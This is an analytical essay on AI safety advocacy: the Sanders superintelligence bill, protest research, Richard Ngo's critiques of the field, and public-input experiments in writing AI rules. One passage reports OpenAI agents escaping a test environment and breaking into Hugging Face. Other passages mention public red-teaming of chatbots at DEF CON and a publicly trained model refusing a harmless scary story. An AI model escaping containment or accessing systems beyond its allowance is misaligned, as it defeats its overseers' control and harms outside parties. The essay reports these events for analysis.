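In February 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Sanders published a nine-minute video of the meeting, and a shorter cut spread widely online. That month he told an audience at Stanford that Congress and the public had "not a clue" how fast AI was coming, as Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'*. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils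 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team.

MIRI can claim only some of the credit for this. Sanders had been calling for action against AI companies since 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The bill is also far from becoming law, since both versions are in committee and the Trump administration opposes this kind of regulation.

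### An alliance around everyday harms

Extinction ranks low among the public's worries about AI, so coalition builders prefer to start with other concerns. John Sherman runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to people with no technical background. His brief time at the Center for AI Safety ended over his remarks about burning down laboratories. He told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", though extinction risk is still his main concern.

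Transformer illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a developer is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and his older daughter wants to leave college for a job in construction. They all feel that distant companies are changing their lives without asking, though none of them is thinking about superintelligence. Sherman wants to turn that feeling into pressure that makes unsafe AI bad for business. Customers, workers, investors and voters have considerable influence over a large company, while researchers who write papers have little.

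McCoy sees lost jobs, surveillance, harm to children and data centres as symptoms of one problem, which is that a few billionaires and executives are gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them. People who fear that a company will replace them with a machine are already close to worrying that humanity will lose control of machines. Transformer also argues that organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, which became more pressing after someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman that April.

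*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has already brought together an alliance of this kind. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a parents' group called Parents RISE! and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI and PauseAI also signed, which shows that groups that talk bluntly about extinction are willing to join a broad alliance. These organisations would find it much harder to agree on a bill than to sign a declaration.

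### A small march and 33 local victories

On 21 March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco, starting outside Anthropic's office. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause the most advanced AI research if every other major laboratory did the same. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Similar protests in London have been slightly larger. More than 300 people marched there in February, and hundreds marched again later in the year, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

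Campaigns against data centres have done much better. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in the November 2026 midterms, and that voters passed about 33 that restrict data centres. Voters mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and Landes warns against treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence.

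The local campaigners had an easier task than the marchers, so their better results don't prove that the marchers had the wrong message. Residents can see the site and vote on what happens to it. Nobody outside Anthropic gets a vote on whether it pauses, and the marchers were asking for a promise that would take effect only if every rival made it too. A march about jobs with the same demand might have drawn a bigger crowd without achieving anything.

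### Whether protest changes policy

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, which makes their effects hard to measure. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* by using the weather. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, regardless of local politics. Where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterwards and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms. Each extra protester added well over one Republican vote. Members of Congress from places with large rallies also later voted more conservatively.

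In *Agenda Seeding*, Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. By contrast, using rainfall as an instrumental variable, Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

A newer study is less encouraging. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, 2024) examined 14 movements from 2017 to 2022, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment. It tracked opinion before and after each wave of protest, and compared places with more protest to places with less. The protests set off a lot of activity online but hardly changed what people thought or how they meant to vote. The one exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after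 the killing of George Floyd, which shifted views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats.

Gethin and Pons's study is probably the better guide for a new movement, because it was not limited to famous successes. Of the three studies, only the one on the Tea Party measured how legislators voted, and that movement had rallies nationwide and a party ready to take up its demands. AI safety has neither, so the organisers of a 200-person march can't expect similar results. The research better supports organising in many districts at once, which is closer to what opponents of data centres have done.

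### Keeping catastrophic risk on the agenda

Leicht worries that popular causes will crowd out catastrophic risk or win badly designed laws. Coalition builders answer that catastrophic risk has little to lose because it is already near the bottom of the public's list of concerns. Years of quiet work haven't produced the laws that safety advocates want, and Sherman tells cautious colleagues that they are stuck.

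Experience so far is mixed. Humans First soon turned much of its effort to data centres. In March 2026 Sanders announced a bill to halt data-centre construction, as Responsible Statecraft notes, but he still proposed the superintelligence ban six months later. For him, at least, the popular cause didn't displace the ban. But only the opponents of data centres have won anything binding, and a coalition's leaders will be tempted to spend their money where they are winning. Restricting where companies build may slow them down a little, but it doesn't make a model easier to control.

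The Sanders bill also shows how a popular law could go wrong. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold that Leicht uses as his example of a rule that dates quickly. The bill partly addresses this by having the head of the new department adjust the number every year. The pause creates a less obvious problem, because nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems while it lasted, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, is one of the main tools of technical safety research. Unless the law made an exception, the pause would stop safety teams from doing much of their work on the most capable models. A safety researcher would probably notice this on a first reading, which is a good reason to involve researchers when a coalition drafts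 its bills.

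## The case for seeking less power

Quiet lobbying and mass campaigning are both ways for safety advocates to gain influence. Richard Ngo thinks that seeking influence can itself turn people against advocates. Ngo had worked on DeepMind's safety team and was working at OpenAI when he published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in 2024. OpenAI did not review the post, and Ngo added a note about his job after readers complained that he hadn't mentioned it.

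### Power-seeking without bad motives

Ngo calls a community "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. The definition doesn't depend on motives, so an entirely selfless group could meet it. Safety groups raise money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values that AI systems learn. They also favour job and grant applicants who already worry about AI risk, keep some research secret, and recruit students, some of them still in high school.

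Ngo doesn't think these are necessarily mistakes, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power helps bring about almost any consequence. They believe time is short and the rest of the world will react too late. They also concentrate on a fairly uniform elite, partly because their field is newer than, say, environmentalism.

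Outsiders resist groups that gather power, even well-meaning ones. People who want power usually have a good argument for getting it, so outsiders often set the argument aside and ask who would end up stronger. Ngo considers this a useful habit. By 2024 the resistance included attacks on companies for withholding their models and on billionaires for directing research, as well as conspiratorial news stories. AI ethics researchers asked whose values the machines would follow, and a new movement campaigned for faster progress and open-source AI. Ngo warns against worrying too much about bad publicity, because avoiding it can do more harm than the publicity itself. But damage to a group's reputation adds up, and a group that feels under attack finds it harder to think clearly.

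He also expected the stakes to rise. People who took AI seriously early could turn modest amounts of money, time and contacts into a lot of power, and safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies. These ways of gaining power become riskier once people who are better at power struggles get involved. This forecast has held up well. The industry now has its own super PACs, and a British prime minister has set up a cabinet committee on AI.

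Ngo would have safety groups seek legitimacy by informing the public and keeping power spread out, and would also have them value competence over agreement. He argues that officials will see the dangers for themselves as AI becomes more capable, so whether they worry about AI today matters less than whether they can respond sensibly under stress. A safety group that took this advice might prefer a capable sceptic to a mediocre ally as head of a testing body.

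Ngo later added a point that he thinks may matter most in practice. Someone who feels responsible for *ensuring* that AI goes well needs a plan that works even if other people are unreasonable, and so tries to control them. Those people resist, the plan goes worse, and this seems to justify seeking more control. Ngo thinks people should instead make contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

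### How far the 2024 argument holds

Readers objected that AI companies seek far more power than any safety group does. Ngo may have meant his advice sincerely, but it was convenient for his employer, OpenAI, which stood to gain if its critics became more modest. Ngo agreed that the companies strongly seek power, but said that everybody already allows for this. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because if safety groups hold back and companies don't, the companies gain relative power.

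Critics also asked how Ngo knew that AI safety sought more power than the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, which has promoted socialism in Britain since the 19th century. He answered that he had said "most" advocacy groups and that nobody could be certain. His claim is an insider's impression, but someone could check it by comparing what these groups spend on lobbying, whom they hire and what they keep secret.

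The claim about outsiders is easier to test. Researchers could show people the same safety proposal, with the same stated reasons, and vary how much power its backers would gain. If Ngo is right, support should fall as that gain rises.

Events in 2026 suggest that informing the public is less safe than he hoped. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,300 employees of the leading US developers then signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the automation of AI development. METR, which tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research and published a 91-page report. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, presented the letter and the report as parts of a premeditated campaign.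 Its evidence included one organiser's account on an effective altruism forum and another's former employer. One article in a student newspaper doesn't show how most people reacted, but it does show that groups with well-known funders and friends can face this accusation even when they are publishing evidence.

### How safety research helped to build chatbots

Ngo has since left OpenAI, and his criticism has become much harsher. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers hoped to steer the companies but ended up under their influence. The researchers had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do), but Ngo argues that they instead drove a large share of the progress in capabilities. He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

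His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, who all cared about safety, helped develop it as a step towards supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly. It also made chatbots much better products. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger.

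ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model search the web. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, arguing that this would make models more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had meanwhile led OpenAI's effort to build larger models, partly because he wanted a model that could have a real conversation about human values. Irving moved to DeepMind, where few senior people took language models seriously, and in 2020 he helped start its first large one. Anthropic's first paper then presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

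This is good evidence that alignment research sped up commercial AI. Even Sam Marks, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and disagrees with much of the essay, accepts many of the examples. The evidence that researchers were fooling themselves is weaker. Ngo had criticised Amodei for not holding back an influential paper on how models improve with size, but withdrew the criticism after a reader pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. Another reader found that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised an early OpenAI paper on human feedback for measuring how the method breaks down under pressure. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

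Ngo also had a recent dispute with Irving. Resolution, an alignment research organisation that Irving helps to lead, offered Ngo a job and then withdrew the offer over his political statements. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), Ngo says Resolution feared that the statements would put off other recruits. He runs a politics curriculum whose topics include racial differences in IQ, but Irving worried more about his social media posts. Ngo argues that research leaders should defend open inquiry, and he no longer recommends working at Resolution. The dispute doesn't change the published record he cites, but it is a reason for caution about his reading of Irving's motives.

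### Why so few people objected

Ngo thinks the companies could draw the field in because its members almost never criticised powerful people in public. They gave one another the benefit of the doubt, so few pointed out when an argument about safety also suited somebody's employer. He includes himself in this criticism, as he once downvoted a post on this subject because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

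Sam Altman used to argue that fast progress would make AI safer, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo says he avoided doubting this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power. He also remembers colleagues urging one another to preserve their political capital by being careful, though he thinks they were mostly afraid of angering Altman.

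The most useful support is a reply to the essay from someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018. The company's guidance told researchers who were asked about extinction, by journalists or others, to dismiss the idea as science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Changing this took months of internal lobbying, and the resistance came from middle managers, not from the top. This is one person's memory, but it describes a company practice, which is firmer evidence than guesses about colleagues' feelings.

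Money can have a similar effect even when no one is afraid. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by big tech companies are cited more and are more insular in what they cite. That study covers AI research in general, so it can't show that companies captured alignment research.

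Safety researchers chose to depend on AI companies to some extent. *Have we already lost?* (2026) says that the community's plan in 2024 included investing heavily in Anthropic, as a place to do research and as a way to get a "seat at the table". Universities are one alternative. A policy manager in *Studying People to Study AI* funds student fellowships at universities because they offer ethical oversight and more neutrality. Another participant suspected that the safety community is prejudiced against academic research.

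### What other insiders said

Other insiders share Ngo's complaints. Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Eight thought the field was too insular. Some said it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics researchers, who worry about discrimination and concentrated power but often want the same tests and audits as safety researchers. Others wanted more contact with universities and the social sciences, or less jargon. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, suspected the insularity was deliberate, because people preferred to work with those who already thought like them.

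Five of the 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed at all. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Three said the field was too cosy with the companies, and four said its members didn't think enough for themselves.

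McLean chose interviewees partly for variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and nobody from MIRI took part. Ngo was one of the 17, so the interviews aren't fully independent of him. The counts are probably too low, since not every subject came up in every interview. Still, the interviews show that several people held versions of Ngo's view well before the 2026 essay.

Company staff have since become more outspoken. In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised its safety culture, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. These departures and the letter with 1,300 signatures count against the general claim that people in the field won't criticise the powerful. But both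 men spoke out as they left. Mowshowitz notes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that a set of interviews about extinction risk were mostly with former employees, because company culture and sometimes a lack of permission keep current employees quiet.

Such criticism may be quite effective. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026) that pressure from staff, journalists and outside experts has achieved a lot with modest effort, because companies fear losing talented people. Marks expects this leverage to shrink quickly as AI does more of the research. If he is right, staff who are waiting for a better moment to object may have little leverage left by then.

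### Whether restraint would have worked better

Marks says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and would change course if he became convinced that those choices had made things worse, but he isn't convinced yet. He argues that almost any progress in alignment makes AI more useful and so attracts investment, and that the result could have been worse. Current models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor.

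A commenter on the series' opening post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), offered a simpler explanation. The commenter suggested that capabilities may have been much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was always going to inspire some people to race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that the field had a better option. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that for years MIRI itself had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo, who praises MIRI for keeping risky research private, replied that its plan at least failed gracefully, because the first step was to understand the problem.

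Ngo accepts that we can't know how the past decade would have gone without safety researchers at OpenAI, and he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. One critic points out that many of these researchers knew their work might speed up AI and thought other benefits would outweigh the harm. To show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to weigh the harm against those benefits, which he says he can't do reliably.

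Ngo's proposals would make such judgments easier. He wants people to state publicly which beliefs a major decision rests on, and to say so when those beliefs prove wrong or their reasons change. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities at Anthropic, staff and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began advancing them. Such disclosure would show who admits a failed prediction and who quietly finds a new justification, though it wouldn't reveal anyone's true motives.

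Ngo would also give up "alignment research" as a cause to rally around. He says the community has lost "any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds", and he would rather see honest people do science that aims at deep understanding. He thinks that before taking a job or starting a project, they should imagine that many others will make the same choice. He also thinks they should distrust arguments for speeding up AI now to make it safer later, as an investor should distrust a fund manager who promises to sell just before a bubble bursts.

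### Norms and political force

Few people may be able to live by these rules. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 his group discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, published nothing about them and went back to theory. For the next few years it struggled to keep staff and find funding. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became well known because he had worked at OpenAI before he left and spoke out. Ngo concedes that his own money and prestige came largely from OpenAI too. He hopes a small community can learn to reward restraint, even if most people aren't in a position to practise it.

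Restraint also has limits in politics. A later review of the 2024 essay argues that Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that almost any prominent issue will divide them. Without electoral reform, safety groups couldn't prevent this by behaving better, and they need some prominence to get laws passed. The review gave the essay a score of zero for this reason. That seems too harsh, because being open about money and motives could still help a group keep the trust of officials in both parties.

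Other critics of the 2026 essay think better norms will do little without political force. They agree with Ngo that the field was naive about power, but think he repeats the mistake by offering norms as the solution. They argue that even a partly captured regulator affects companies more than an admirable code of conduct among researchers. These critics would let researchers keep their own standards while other people push for enforceable rules, learn from the regulation of nuclear power and biotechnology, and persuade insurers and investors to price in the risk of catastrophe.

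This needn't conflict with what Ngo wants. He doesn't object to people who care about alignment gaining power, as long as they are honest about it and have the integrity to match. But in one version of the plan, researchers would have authority over the people who lobby and raise money for them. Researchers would still decide what counts as safe, and the public would have no more say than before.

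## The case for letting the public help decide what counts as safe

Some philosophers and social scientists argue that technical expertise alone can't settle what makes AI safe, because that depends on choices about whose risks count and how much risk is acceptable. Most arguments about who should influence AI instead assume that specialists will decide what makes it safe.

### Whose risks count

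The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made this case in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, and priorities for safety research were taking shape. Lazar and Nelson called the field's technical agenda inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, companies and institutions around it. They pointed out that big AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety.

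Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger made a similar case that autumn in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, comparing AI with cars. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body and assumed this would protect everyone equally. Women died at much higher rates as a result. The other example is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Its designers didn't make sure it worked on darker skin, and during Covid it routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in some of the worst-hit groups. Vallor and Luger feared that the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, would repeat the mistake by recruiting only technical experts.

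These examples show that a narrow group of experts can overlook other people's risks, but not that the public should decide anything. A more varied team of engineers could have built a crash-test dummy modelled on a woman's body. Vallor and Luger mostly ask for more kinds of expert. Lazar has pursued much the same aim. In November 2023 he helped organise a workshop that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability (reported in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds a lot of overlap in the outcomes the two groups want.

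The stronger argument for involving the public concerns questions that facts alone can't settle. Suppose a safety team has to decide how readily a chatbot should answer questions about drug doses. If it refuses too often, a carer who can't reach a pharmacist may have to guess. If it answers too readily, somebody may use the answer to harm themselves. Researchers can measure how often each mistake happens, but they can't work out from those measurements how many carers it is acceptable to leave without an answer to prevent one overdose.

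Limits on the supply of advanced chips can count as a safety measure because they slow the spread of powerful models. But Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that by raising tension with China, these limits may add as much catastrophic risk as they remove, and that people lose sight of this trade-off once the policy is labeled "safety".

At least one large developer accepts that deciding what counts as safe involves value judgments. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the meaning of "helpful and safe" as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making".

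People have long disagreed about whether the public can help with such decisions. In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that nobody has time to form an informed opinion on everything a modern government does. He wanted to leave the work to experts, with the public supporting or opposing them from outside. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who never hear what people need will end up governing in the interests of a few. He thought people only had to be able to judge how the experts' findings bore on their common concerns, not do the research themselves.

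Under Dewey's division of labour, AI researchers would measure how a model fails, and the public would help decide which failures matter most. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) goes further, arguing that citizens need to take part continuously, with formal channels for dissent before, during and after the choice of values.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic tried something like this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public involvement in technology. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. During training, an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices shape Claude's behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this easier for the public to understand and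 debate than training on the judgments of paid raters, because anyone can read the principles.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles for an AI constitution. Anthropic had compiled its own constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't track race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilot runs without this filter produced more low-quality responses. The filter probably excluded many people who were less interested in AI. The researchers thought it wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of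 ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of a product don't both read about it and discuss it.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

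Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and rules that this kind of training couldn't teach. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

The researchers ranked the remaining statements by how much different groups of voters agreed with them. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. After merging similar statements, they reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a public constitution of 75 principles. They then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's 58 principles, and kept everything else the same.

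About half of the ideas appeared in both the public's constitution and Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often warned against bad behaviour.

The lists also differ in how they handle catastrophic risk. Roughly the last quarter of Anthropic's principles deal with threats to humanity and an AI's own ambitions, and favour answers that show less interest in self-preservation, self-replication or unnecessary power. The public's constitution has principles against controlling humans and threatening or eradicating humanity, but it doesn't mention self-preservation or self-replication. That fits Dewey's division of labour quite well, since people don't need technical training to object to AI ruling them, and specialists can work out which early signs to look for.

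### How the consensus score works

A simple majority vote would let a large group outvote a small one on every principle. Polis tries to prevent this with a consensus score. The software first sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

(number who agreed + 1) ÷ (number of votes + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates across all groups. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep the first few votes from changing it sharply.

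Here is an example with two groups and two statements:

| | Group A | Group B | Consensus score | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90 of 98 agree: 91/100 = 0.91 | 20 of 38 agree: 21/40 = 0.525 | 0.91 × 0.525 = 0.48 | 81% |
| Statement 2 | 75 of 98 agree: 76/100 = 0.76 | 29 of 38 agree: 30/40 = 0.75 | 0.76 × 0.75 = 0.57 | 76% |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote. Statement 2 wins on consensus, because about three-quarters of each group support it, while group B is almost evenly split on statement 1.

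Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, where the cut-off was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to reach that score, or at least 72% in one if the other is unanimous.

This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. A small group that votes together can block a principle. But the software has to recognise it as a group first. Polis found only two groups in Anthropic's experiment, and a minority too small or scattered to form its own group gets no special protection. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, also add up to more than the 1,002 participants.)

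The score can also produce odd rankings. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups, one with 70% of the voters and the other with 30%, and a statement that 60% of all voters support. If support is 60% in both groups, the statement scores 0.36. If everyone in the small group supports it but only 43% of the large group does, it scores 0.43. So a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support can rank above one that has a majority in both groups.

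Blair and colleagues propose scoring a statement across many divisions of the participants instead of just one. For every other statement in the conversation, they would separate the people who agreed with it from those who didn't, measure support for the scored statement on each side, and average the results. In their tests, scores of this kind were much less sensitive to missing votes, which matters because participants usually see only a fraction of the statements. In Anthropic's experiment, which had 275 statements, the votes covered at most about 14% of the possible participant-statement pairs.

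Scoring statements by consensus leaves out the questions that divide people. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, and neither statement was included. The researchers also didn't ask which principle should take priority when two conflict, and left that to the model. So the exercise gave the least guidance on disputes about values, which experts have the weakest claim to settle alone.

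### What changed in the model

The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. On a test for social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, with a relatively large improvement on disability.

Human raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this gap as only just statistically significant. The effect is small, but this rating was the one most directly about safety, and the public's constitution didn't improve it.

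The public's model also matched American political opinion slightly less well, by two or three percentage points across the whole spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial AI.

Some individual answers differed a lot between the two models. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public's model also refused to write a scary story about death, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. Asked whether it could learn new things, it said it was designed to continuously learn and improve, while the other model correctly said its training was fixed. The public's constitution contains several principles about truthfulness, but it also favours answers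 that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", and nobody had decided which should take priority.

These answers suggest that the public's principles had some effect, but the researchers had no direct measure of how reliably the model followed them. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained with constitutional AI follows any specific principle.

Anthropic made limited use of the results in its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

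### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in setting up a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It later created a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, OODA Loop reported. By early 2025 the company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, though it acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

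OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a public survey that led the company to change its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 chatbot requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. They didn't read the Model Spec. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and the researchers compared the two sets of rankings.

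On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec itself matches people's views, because the ranking model was trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced its interpretation of the Spec.

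Researchers and an AI model then drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever party or politician it concerns. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because this risked political targeting on a huge scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards.

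The same survey had asked people to rate and write criteria for a good answer. In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released the resulting collection of about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). One request comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the model to clearly object on moral grounds, while others wanted a neutral tone or a warning about the legal penalties. The full collection keeps such disagreements. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

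In a follow-up with 982 people, the criteria correctly predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A rule can therefore suit the average participant fairly well but many individuals badly.

Surveys like these also can't reveal that somebody wanted something quite different if all the answers on offer are similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem in its 2025 study by having a model write answers from several different points of view.

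People can also take part by testing models. In August 2023, leading developers let visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, try to make their chatbots misbehave. An event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa in February 2024 combined this kind of testing with discussion of how AI might affect Black life. Testing by outsiders seems well suited to problems like the pulse oximeter's, where the people at risk may notice a fault that the designers missed. But it gives them less say over how the developer responds.

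### Who takes part and what they know

None of these exercises represents everyone affected by AI. Anthropic's participants all lived in the United States and followed AI news, but people who know nothing about chatbots can also lose a job or be refused a loan because of an AI system. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. How participants were chosen is a bigger problem than how many there were, since 1,000 people is a normal sample for an opinion poll.

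Developers could fix much of this with translation and more money, and the study by Zhang and colleagues shows that much larger samples are possible. Even a flawed sample is likely to be more varied than the staff of one company, which is a good reason to listen to its members, but not to treat their answers as the will of the people. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their own participants speak for the public.

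Lippmann would have worried instead that participants know too little. In both companies' main studies, people gave their views without discussion. OpenAI points out that participants judged questions such as erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot. More time and information would probably help. When Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked citizens to review genetic research in 1976, they spent months on it and questioned scientists. A developer could arrange a similar review for a few important decisions, though hardly for every default setting.

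### Who has the last word

In both cases the company kept the final decision. In its instructions, Anthropic told participants that it would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and that participants would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Anthropic did use the rules this way, but for an experimental chatbot, and only one principle is known to have reached Claude. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in the Model Spec, but its staff approve every update. It also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals for the rules with the highest authority, which include its firmest safety limits.

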